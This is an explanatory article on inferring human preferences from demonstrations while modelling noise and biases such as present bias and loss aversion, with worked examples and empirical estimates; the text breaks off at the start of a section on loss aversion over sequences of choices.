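# Modelling human bias and bounded rationality when learning from human demonstrations

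## How machines learn from human behaviour, and two kinds of error in it

Learning from human demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out how to act from records of what people did. Engineers use it when they cannot write down what they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, which comes with a score (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which nobody has a formula for scoring. For tasks like these, the program learns from a recording of a competent person doing the job.

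People are impatient, dislike losses more than they enjoy gains, plan only a few moves ahead and sometimes press the wrong button. Some of these errors are systematic and others are random, and a machine learning from people has to treat the two differently. Explaining how requires a fairly exact model of human choice.

### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard had worked out by 1960. For example, a driver who parks outdoors in winter can fit a windscreen cover in the evening or go straight to bed. If the windscreen is uncovered and frost forms, the driver must scrape off the ice in the morning or take the bus.

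The *states* are the situations that can arise: evening, a clear morning and a frozen morning. The *actions* are what the driver can do in each state. The *transitions* are the probabilities of passing from one state to the next. Frost comes on half of all nights, so bare glass leads to a frozen morning with probability 0.5, while covered glass always leads to a clear one. The *reward* is a number for each action taken by itself. It is −3 for fitting the cover, −10 for scraping, −12 for the bus and 0 for everything else. The *discount factor* γ is the weight on what happens one step later. Here it is 0.8, which is steep discounting for a single night but keeps the arithmetic short.

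A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To find the best one, the driver needs the *action value* Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of the values one step later:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum is over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each one. On a frozen morning, the better action is to scrape the glass, which is worth −10. Covering the glass in the evening is worth −3 + 0.8 × 0 = −3, and leaving it bare is worth 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × −10) = −4, so an ideal chooser covers the glass every night.

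### Copying the choice or inferring the reward

Suppose a program has a log of this driver's evenings and mornings over a whole winter. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It is ordinary supervised learning and involves no assumption about why the driver acted or whether the action was wise.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer the reward function behind a person's actions. To do this, the program needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) treats behaviour as the result of a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner's assumption about the planner is its *human model*. IRL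 inverts this model to find which rewards would have led to the observed behaviour.

The extra work is useful when circumstances change. Suppose the driver moves to a milder town, where frost comes on one night in ten. A cloned policy keeps covering the glass in the evening. A program that has learned the penalties can solve the Bellman equation again, and the solution now favours leaving the glass bare, at −0.8, over covering it, at −3.

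Economists also infer what people want from their choices, in order to predict the effects of policy changes. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past sales cannot show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists, including Rust, estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated other tax rates. Such work belongs to dynamic discrete choice, a field that developed in the 1980s, more than a decade before inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both fields infer rewards by inverting a Markov decision process, and researchers in each independently derived nearly the same equations.

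How much a bias matters depends on what the program is for. A program meant to predict people will predict worse if the bias is removed. Cloning is adequate for this while conditions stay the same, but IRL with a realistic human model is probably better when they change. A program that has to act like people, such as a simulated pedestrian for testing self-driving cars, should also have the bias, and cloning reproduces it without anyone having to describe it.

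An assistant that acts for people needs to know what they want. Someone who wants help with winter mornings wants clear glass, so an assistant that has learned from them to forget the cover is no use. Cloning doesn't try to separate what people want from how they fall short of it. IRL does, but it succeeds only if its human model is about right.

The aims of predicting behaviour and recommending it are easy to confuse. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a reward function to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a map of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues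 proposed using the same reward function to recommend routes. If taxi drivers avoid a road out of habit, learning that habit improves the prediction but makes the recommendation worse. According to Rawat and Rust, Google Maps has since applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

Most of this work relies on a single human model. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

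P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person picks higher-valued actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes perfect. With two actions, the person picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)), where the difference is between the values of the two actions. For the driver in the evening the difference is 1, so the probability of fitting the cover is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. Mistakes are rarer when the difference is larger. On a frozen morning, scraping is worth 2 more than taking the bus, so at β = 1 the driver scrapes with probability 0.88.

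A value of β is meaningful only relative to a fixed reward scale. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices determine only the product of β and the rewards.

The formula has several origins, which offer different explanations for why the driver at β = 1 leaves the glass bare on 27% of nights. In economics it comes from *random utility*. The driver adds a private term to each action's value, for reasons the observer cannot see (a sore back, a good film on television), and picks the action with the higher total. If the private terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with spread 1/β, the choices the observer sees follow the Boltzmann probabilities exactly. Daniel McFadden set this out for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended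 it to sequences of choices in 1987. On this account, the bare nights are not mistakes, because the driver had reasons that were missing from the log.

Ziebart and colleagues started instead from recorded averages, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce these averages. They chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would add assumptions that the data don't support. The probability is again exponential in reward, but it applies to whole routes, whereas the formula above applies to one action at a time. The difference can be large. Suppose three routes from A to B are equally good, and two of them share their first turning. The action-by-action model gives those two a probability of one quarter each and the other route one half, while the whole-route model gives each route one third.

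In another derivation, the bare nights are a failing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start with a person who settles for "good enough" and whose reward therefore falls short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Maximising entropy under that constraint gives the Boltzmann formula again, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. The driver's average shortfall in the evening choice is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3. Jeon and colleagues conclude that settling for good enough and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. That seems too strong, because the derivation constrains only an average, and a person who takes the first option above some threshold need not rank the remaining options at all.

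The model also has the known flaw of implying that the odds between two actions stay the same whatever other actions are available. If the driver gets a second, identical cover and using it counts as a separate action, the predicted chance of covering the glass rises from 0.73 to 0.84. Pitis discusses a standard repair, the nested logit model, which groups similar options so that adding one mainly lowers the probabilities of the others in its group.

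### Noise, bias and bounded rationality

The Boltzmann-rational model describes *noise*, which is random variation in choice from one occasion to the next. A *bias* is a systematic departure from the best choice that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. Whenever β is above 0, the formula gives a better action a higher probability than a worse one, so an observer who watches the noisy driver for a hundred nights will very probably see the driver make the right choice most often. A driver who underrates the chance of frost may leave the windscreen uncovered on all hundred nights, and watching for longer does not reveal the right choice.

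Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People regularly underestimate how long their own work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. Under a noise model, it is just as possible that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

Calling something a bias presupposes a standard. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) define a person as irrational if, for at least one possible reward function, the person's planner returns a policy with lower expected value than the best one. Expected value depends on a discount factor that the modeller has to choose, so the modeller partly decides whether a very impatient driver is biased or just impatient.

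Much of both noise and bias arises because thinking takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the ideal chooser of economic theory as someone who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve any resulting optimisation problem. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1955) wanted to replace this ideal with a chooser whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. He later named the idea *bounded rationality*. In *Rationality, bounded*, Simon (2008) divides the limits into two kinds, those of knowledge and those of computational capacity.

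Bounded rationality can lead to either noise or bias. Jeon and colleagues derive noise from it. Shah and colleagues model limited computation as a short planning horizon, which produces a bias. A driver who never thinks past bedtime, for example, compares −3 with 0 and leaves the glass bare every night. Rawat and Rust observe that people cannot be perfect optimisers, since chess programs now beat every human player, but they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly calls for richer models than the Boltzmann formula.

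### A bias as a change to one part of the equation

Psychologists have catalogued many biases, often without equations. Chan and colleagues organised biases by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann choice gives noise. Distorting the transitions gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Applying a nonlinear function to the rewards gives loss aversion, or indifference to the size of a gain or loss, and changing the discounting gives various forms of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues used the altered equations to simulate people and test how well a learner recovers those people's rewards. The table applies the scheme to the driver's evening.

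| Part changed | The change | Value of covering | Value of leaving bare | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3 | −4 | Covers every night |
| Maximum | Boltzmann choice tonight, β = 1 | −3 | −4 | Covers on 73% of nights |
| Transitions | Believes frost comes on 3 nights in 10 | −3 | −2.4 | Never covers |
| Rewards | Feels a cost of x as ln(1 + x) | −1.39 | −0.96 | Never covers |
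| Discounting | γ = 0.5 instead of 0.8 | −3 | −2.5 | Never covers |

The row for the maximum is a simplification, because the driver's choices will be just as noisy tomorrow morning and the driver may allow for that tonight. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, the possibility of taking the bus by mistake lowers the value of a frozen morning from −10 to −10.24, which raises the chance of covering to 0.75. In the economists' version, the driver takes the bus only for a private reason, so having the choice raises the value of a frozen morning to −9.87 and lowers the chance of covering to 0.72.

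People tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. Chan and colleagues model this bias by changing how the equation adds present reward to future value. Although real people combine several biases at once, the scheme is still useful because it turns the idea that people are irrational into a specific planner, which a computer can run forwards to simulate a person or backwards to infer a reward.

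Inferring a driver's preferences and biases from behaviour is the hard part, as the last three rows suggest. A driver who underestimates the risk of frost, one who feels large losses too faintly and one who discounts the morning too heavily all leave the same log of bare windscreens. An unbiased driver who minds scraping less, valuing it at −6 instead of −10, also leaves that log, because leaving the glass bare is then worth −2.4 and is the right choice.

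## Impatience and plans that change over time

A driver who gives too little weight to the next morning may be impatient, or may have preferences that change as time passes. Suppose someone asks the driver at lunchtime whether to cover the windscreen that night. An impatient driver says no, because scraping off the ice tomorrow hardly matters to them, and says no again at bedtime. A driver whose preferences change sincerely says yes at lunchtime but goes to bed without covering it. A record of whether the windscreen was covered each night would look the same for both drivers. A program meant to help the second driver has to decide which preference to follow, the one at lunchtime or the one at bedtime.

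### Exponential, hyperbolic and present-biased discounting

The Bellman equation multiplies future value by γ once per step, so a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. This is *exponential discounting*. *Hyperbolic discounting* uses the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. This hyperbolic weight drops steeply at first and then levels off.

Economists more often use present bias, or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a formula that goes back to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997. An immediate reward keeps its full weight, and a reward t steps later has weight b × γ^t. The *present-bias factor* b is below 1 for a present-biased person, and b = 1 gives exponential discounting again. For a driver with γ = 0.8 as before and b = 0.7, covering the glass at bedtime is worth −3 and leaving it bare is worth 0.7 × −4 = −2.8, so the driver leaves it bare. At lunchtime both costs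 are still in the future, so b applies to both. Covering the glass is then worth −2.1 and leaving it bare is worth −2.8, so the driver intends to cover it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example with money and a hyperbolic discounter whose discount rate k is 1 per day. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, this person values them at 100 and 110/2 = 55, and takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days further off, the values are 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, and the person would rather wait for the $110, which is a *preference reversal*. The preference switches when the $100 is nine days away, where 100/10 and 110/11 both equal 10.

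The table compares this person with two exponential discounters and a present-biased one.

| Discounting | $100 now or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 100 or **104.50** | 21.46 or **22.43** | No |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | **100** or 88 | **0.12** or 0.11 | No |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | **100** or 55 | 3.23 or **3.44** | Yes |
| Present-biased, b = 0.75, γ = 0.99 | **100** or 81.68 | 55.48 or **60.42** | Yes |

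The reversal in the hyperbolic example requires extreme impatience. Anyone with k below 0.1 per day would take the $110 in both cases, and at k = 1 a payment of $100 due in a month is worth about $3 today. The present-biased person switches to the $100 with much milder discounting, and only when it becomes immediate.

### Impatience without inconsistency

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) call a way of discounting temporally consistent if delaying two streams of reward by the same amount never changes which one the person prefers. They credit Strotz (1955) with the result that only exponential discounting has this property.

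A choice between a reward at delay t and one at delay t + 1 depends on the ratio of their weights. For the hyperbolic discounter above, that ratio is 0.5 today and 31/32, or 0.97, in thirty days. Any two amounts whose ratio falls between these figures will produce a reversal, as 100 and 110 do, with a ratio of 0.91. To rule out reversals for all amounts, the ratio must be the same at every delay, which means the weights must be powers of a single number.

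A low discount factor therefore makes an agent short-sighted in a consistent way. The driver with γ = 0.5 prefers bare glass at both lunchtime and bedtime. Cheung (2024) notes that exponential discounters in general may be impatient enough to choose the smaller, sooner reward at every date, but that their preference never changes just because time passes.

A short planning horizon is consistent if it ends on a fixed date, as for a tenant who is leaving in June and doesn't care what happens to the flat afterwards, but generally inconsistent if it moves forward with the person. Suppose someone counts only today's and tomorrow's rewards, and can have either 5 on Tuesday or 9 on Wednesday. On Monday they count only the 5, so they prefer it. On Tuesday they count both and prefer the 9. This reversal is the opposite of the one present bias causes, since the person becomes more patient as the rewards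 get closer.

Authors don't always distinguish impatience from inconsistency. *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (Zatezalo, 2023) labels one of its simulated demonstrators "present bias", though it has an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, which makes it impatient but not inconsistent in the terms used here.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated planners

A discount formula does not settle what a person with changing preferences will do, because it leaves open whether they see the change coming. Skalse and Abate show this with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home at any point is worth 0 and ends the matter. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the options are worth:

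- buy, exercise, enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1
- buy, then go home: −1 + 0/2 = −1
- go home straight away: 0

The best plan is to buy the membership and use it. One step later, with the membership paid for, the values are:

- exercise, enjoy: −16 + 30/2 = −1
- go home: 0

Now the person would rather go home. The benefits are closer, so they count for 5 more than before, but the effort of exercising is now immediate and counts for 8 more against it.

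A *resolute* planner chooses the best plan at the start and follows it even if their preferences later change, so they buy the membership and exercise. A *naive* planner chooses the best plan again at each step, wrongly assuming that they will carry it out. They buy the membership and go home, which is the worst of the three outcomes as judged at the start. A *sophisticated* planner predicts their own later choices and plans around them. They know that they would not exercise, so they compare buying the membership (−1) with not buying it (0), and do not buy.

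Skalse and Abate prove that all three planners behave identically under exponential discounting. In the gym example, an exponential discounter buys a membership and exercises if γ is above about 0.59, and otherwise goes home at once. An exponential discounter never pays for a membership and then doesn't use it, whatever the value of γ. An unused membership is therefore some evidence of naive planning, although it could also come from noise, or from the person learning something about the gym after paying. The sophisticated planner makes a single decision to go home, as would someone who hates exercise, so that decision can't distinguish between them.

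A resolute planner may have to act differently in the same state depending on when they reach it, so a rule based only on the current state is not always enough. Sophisticated planning can have several solutions with different values, and Skalse and Abate select one by assuming that the person chooses between equally good actions with equal probability. They also assume that every task ends after a limited number of steps, because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity.

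They then add Boltzmann noise to each planner to get three human models, and leave open which fits people best. Their main theorems, which a later section covers, concern how much of the reward function cannot be determined from choices made according to these models.

### A planner with a delay parameter

The ordinary Bellman equation needs only the state and the action, because exponential discounting looks the same from every moment. For the other kinds, the value of an action also depends on how far ahead the person is looking. Evans and colleagues therefore add a delay d. With R for the reward and β for the rationality parameter, their model is:

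P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, d))

Q(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + the average of Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

The average is over the next state s′ and over the action a′ that the person expects to take there. The value of an action depends on the predicted next action, which depends on the values of the options at that point, and so on until the task ends. When the person actually acts, d is 0.

The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict the future action a′. The naive planner uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), which assumes the future self will value outcomes as they look from today. The sophisticated planner uses P(a′ | s′, 0), which is how the future self will actually choose.

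In the gym example with β = 1, the naive planner expects to exercise with probability 0.88, because before buying the membership, exercising looks better than going home by −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. After buying, exercising looks worse by 1, and the actual probability is 0.27. The sophisticated planner expects 0.27 from the start. As a result, the naive planner buys the membership with probability 0.68 and the sophisticated planner with probability 0.39.

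To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues run the model backwards. They describe a person by the reward of each outcome, their beliefs about the world, the discount rate k, the rationality parameter β, and a type, which is naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. For any combination of these, the equations give the probability of the moves that the person made. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability of the combination:

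P(person | moves) ∝ P(moves | person) × P(person)

The result is a *joint posterior*, a probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. The priors are uniform within fixed limits. Evans and colleagues divide each continuous quantity into a grid and sum over all the combinations exactly, which is practical only because the problems are tiny. They wrote the planner as a short program in WebPPL, a language that automates this kind of inference, so modelling a different bias would require changing only the planner.

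### The donut shop and the vegetarian cafe

Their test case is a small map on which a person walks to lunch. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop, one slightly closer to the starting point than the other. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is especially tempting when it is nearby.

Alice takes the shortest path to the cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way, though she started nearer to another branch. This makes no sense as a plan, because she would have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted donuts and kept walking if she wanted the cafe. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not much more, since she didn't resist the donuts.

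Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. Her detour is informative about both the cafe's value and her discount rate. If she valued the cafe little, she would have gone straight for donuts, and if she valued it very highly, she could have walked past the shop without giving in. The cafe's value must therefore fall within a range that depends on her discount rate.

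If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, the same walk has another explanation. She might have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. Her beliefs and tastes are then correlated in the posterior. She probably likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but if she thought it was closed, we can't infer from her walk how much she likes them.

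In the last example, the same person goes out three times, eats donuts twice and reaches the cafe once, by Beth's detour. The model with time inconsistency gives a posterior probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that this person prefers the cafe. A model without it infers that they prefer donuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of future choices less precise.

A probability of 0.59 is only a little above one half, and it rises when the prior makes high noise less likely. Counting visits favours donuts by two to one, but a single detour outweighs that count, because an agent who preferred donuts and acted without noise would have no reason to make it.

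Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice and knew that the walker was well informed. They rated four explanations, including wanting variety, from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth's.

In the second experiment, participants saw only one walk, had no reason to think the walker was well informed, and wrote their own explanations (31 people for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's). This time they gave mistaken beliefs and plain preferences as explanations more often than temptation. The model also ranked both above temptation, because even a naive or sophisticated planner takes these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

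In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as a majority that agrees with the model's 59%. But their margin of error is 7 points either way, so the data are also compatible with an even split.

The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain behaviour by temptation and foresight when the story suggests those explanations. None of the three experiments can show that the inferences are correct, because the walkers are invented and have no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

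### How present-biased people are

Economists have estimated b many times, and their estimates depend heavily on what people are choosing between. The broadest survey, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimated b at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86). The estimate for real work fell between those for money and consumption.

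The gap makes sense because people don't necessarily enjoy money when they receive it. Someone who takes $100 today may not spend it for weeks, so a choice between dated payments may not reveal much about impatience for pleasure. The $100 and $110 example therefore illustrates the arithmetic better than it describes people. The evidence on work is more relevant to the driver, who has to either go out in the cold tonight or scrape ice tomorrow.

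In a typical work experiment, people decide how many dull tasks to do on a given day, making some of these decisions in advance and some on the day itself. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) compared such choices with choices about money and found clear present bias for work but very limited time inconsistency for money. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose 10 to 12% fewer transcription tasks for immediate work than for any later date, which implies a b of 0.83.

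Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a three-day version online. Participants typed out strings of characters for a few pence per job, and each job took more typing than the one before. All the pay arrived on the third day, so on the first two days participants chose between immediate or delayed work for delayed pay. On the third day, both work and pay were immediate. This design let the researchers estimate b separately for work and for money. Participants took on 14% more jobs for a future day than for the same day, and the timing of the pay made almost no difference.

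*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covers a single experimental method, in which people divide a budget of money or work between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. The table lists its averages, before correction for selective reporting, alongside the other estimates.

| Source | Evidence | b for money | b for other rewards |
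|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | 86 studies | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Imai and colleagues | 220 estimates from 28 articles | 0.98–0.99 | 0.88–0.91 (work) |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 100 people, seven weeks | – | 0.83 (work) |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 80 people, three days | 0.95–1.09 | 0.70–0.79 (work) |

Nearly all of these point to present bias for work and little or none for money, but the size is much less certain. Researchers seem to report present bias more readily than its absence, and different methods of correcting for this give different results. One standard correction moved Imai and colleagues' estimate for work to 0.99, which is practically no bias, while two others gave 0.90 and 0.93. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the broad survey, gave a corrected figure for money of 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.92.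 The newer figure of 0.94 lies outside that interval.

The design of an experiment also affects how much present bias it finds. Researchers usually ask for many decisions and then carry out one at random, so any given choice probably won't take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to count. If this result holds up, the usual method understates how tempting it is to put off real work.

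"Now" is also shorter than one step in a model with daily steps. In the money studies that Imai and colleagues reviewed, present bias was stronger when people got the immediate payment before leaving the session than when they got it later that day.

People also differ from one another. When Cerrone and colleagues fitted each participant separately, about two thirds had a b below 1 for work. The median was 0.91, much closer to 1 than the 0.70 to 0.79 they got by pooling everyone. For money, 41 of the 80 participants leaned towards present bias and 39 leaned the other way, so an average b near 1 can hide many people who are not consistent. Some choices that look hyperbolic may also come from the difficulty of comparing delayed rewards and not from impatience, as a later section discusses.

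The evidence is most divided on whether people are naive or sophisticated. Researchers measure this by asking participants to predict their own later choices. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people foresee only 9 to 18% of their present bias, which makes them almost entirely naive. In Cerrone and colleagues' experiment, participants predicted that they would do 10% fewer tasks on the day, but they did 14% fewer. They behaved as if they believed their b was 0.80 to 0.88, so they foresaw roughly 60% of the bias.

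Cerrone and colleagues criticise the earlier study for assuming that present bias is the same for work and money. That assumption cannot explain the gap, because applying it to their own data raises the estimate of self-knowledge to about 90%. However, their sample was small and the difference between predicted and actual bias was not statistically significant, so their data do not rule out full sophistication.

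This uncertainty is large enough to change what a learner would predict. The driver at bedtime compares −3 for covering the glass with b × −4 for leaving it bare, and covers it only if b is above 0.75. Cheung and colleagues report an average b of 0.75 for rewards other than money, and the range from Cerrone and colleagues includes values above and below that. A program that assumed a published average could easily be wrong about a particular driver, which is a reason to infer the discounting from each person's own choices, as Evans and colleagues do.

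## Loss aversion and distorted views of risk

People weigh an outcome differently depending on whether they see it as a gain or a loss, and on how likely it is. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, models both effects. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the model, and most later work uses the revised version.

### Prospect theory

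The theory starts from a *reference point*, the outcome that a person treats as neutral, which is often whatever they have now. Anything better is a gain and anything worse is a loss. If x is the distance from the reference point, the *value function* is:

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and −λ × (−x)^α for a loss

The exponent α is usually below 1, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The *loss aversion coefficient* λ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size.

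Suppose someone can toss a coin to win $150 or lose $100. The toss is worth $25 on average. With λ = 2.25 and α = 1, which makes value linear, it scores 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5. Refusing scores 0, so this person refuses. Anyone with a λ below 1.5 would accept.

People also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and large ones smaller. Tversky and Kahneman replace a probability p with the weight:

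w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

They estimate δ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain then counts as 13%, and a 95% chance counts as 79%. The people they tested valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, and a 95% chance at only $78. The same people considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, which helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

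When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight on each one is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). The weights on losses are calculated the same way, starting from the worst loss. The 1979 version weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that a person would prefer a gamble that was plainly worse than another. With all the 1992 parameters, the coin toss has a value of about −24, so the person still refuses it.

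These parameters come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts. They got a flat fee of $25, so they never won or lost the sums on the screen. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25.

Their answers also show why the theory needs a reference point. In one question, the students started from an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. To accept a loss $30 larger, they wanted a prize $62 larger. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every outcome, so that no outcome was a loss. To accept a $30 cut in the worse outcome, the students then wanted only $29 more in the better one.

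### How large and how general loss aversion is

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the original results for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker. This is good evidence about which option people tend to prefer, but it doesn't establish the size of λ.

In the largest survey of estimates, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.10. The distribution has a long upper tail, and an earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), gave a median of 1.69. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) obtained the raw data behind 17 articles, fitted the same model to all of it, and got a mean of only 1.31.

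The gap may be partly due to how researchers measure loss aversion. They often offer people a fixed prize alongside a list of possible losses, most of them smaller than the prize. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that random answers then look like loss aversion. In one such list, with a prize of $100 and losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100, a person who answers at random gets an average λ of 3.47. Combining many studies that use this method can't remove the error.

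In an online experiment by Zeif and Yechiam, 23% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6 when they saw the usual list of possible losses. The share rose to 51% when the losses ranged equally above and below the prize and came in random order. Across five such studies with 2,001 people, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small sums, slight loss aversion at $40, and a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.54 at $100.

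Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, replied that accepting an even bet doesn't prove a λ of 1. Someone who weights a 50% chance of winning as 0.5 and a 50% chance of losing as 0.4 will be indifferent to the bet if λ is 1.25. The study used a longer series of questions to separate λ from probability weighting, and estimated λ at 1.25 to 1.45 whether the sums were around €10 or €2,000. However, the 266 participants were students choosing between hypothetical payments. Correcting for probability weighting can also lower the estimate of λ. With the 1992 weights of 0.42 for winning and 0.45 for losing, someone indifferent to an even bet has a λ of 0.93.

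| Source | Evidence | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 25 graduate students | 2.25 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 published estimates | 1.96 |
| Walasek and colleagues | Raw data from 17 articles | 1.31 |
| Zeif and Yechiam | Online, balanced losses | 0.92 at $6, 1.54 at $100 |
| Bleichrodt and L’Haridon | 266 students | 1.25–1.45 |

Averages also conceal large differences between people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues ran three representative surveys covering 3,000 US adults and estimated that about half have a λ below 1. In one survey, 60% accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses money on average. Only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh accepted it. Experts had predicted about 30% for both groups.

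When nothing could be lost, only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students, so the public's answers don't reflect a general taste for gambling. Since most earlier estimates came from students, a program that assumes λ = 2.25 could get the direction of the bias wrong for half the adults it models.

For large sums, loss aversion is probably real on average but weaker than the 1992 estimate. The remaining disagreement over λ can still change whether a model predicts that someone will accept a gamble. With linear value, the toss for $150 or −$100 scores +9.5 at a λ of 1.31 and −22.75 at 1.955. Ryan Oprea's experiments, covered in a later section, also suggest that some choices that look loss-averse come from the difficulty of evaluating gambles.

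### Loss aversion over a sequence of choices

Prospect theory describes single gambles, so before applying it to a Markov decision process, a modeller has to decide what counts as a gain or a loss, such as the reward at each step, the difference between what happens and what the person expected, or the total reward at the end.

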